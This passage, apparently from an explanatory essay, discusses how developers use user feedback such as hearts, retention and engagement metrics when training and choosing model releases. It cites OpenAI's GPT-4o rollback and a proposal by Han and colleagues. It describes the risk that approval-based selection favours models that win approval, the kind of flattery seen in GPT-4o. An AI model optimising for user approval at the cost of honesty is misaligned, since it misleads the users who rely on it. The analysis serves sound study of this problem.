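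User feedback was also among the signals OpenAI was monitoring when it recognised the problem with GPT-4o. If a developer only monitors feedback, the policy is under no direct pressure to win approval. This is less true if the developer also uses the feedback to choose between versions. Han and colleagues suggest blocking any release with a lower predicted rate of hearts, alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety. Over many releases, this would also favour whatever earns hearts, though more slowly than training would.

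Developers differ in what they say they want to optimise. OpenAI's stated aim after the rollback was long-term satisfaction, and Han and colleagues list retention and trust as signals to explore next. CHAI's *Applied Research*, an undated page on the company's website, presents better AI as the only way to increase "metrics such as monetization and engagement". It doesn't explain which of those metrics should take priority when they give conflicting results, as conversation length and retention did in the company's 30-day test.
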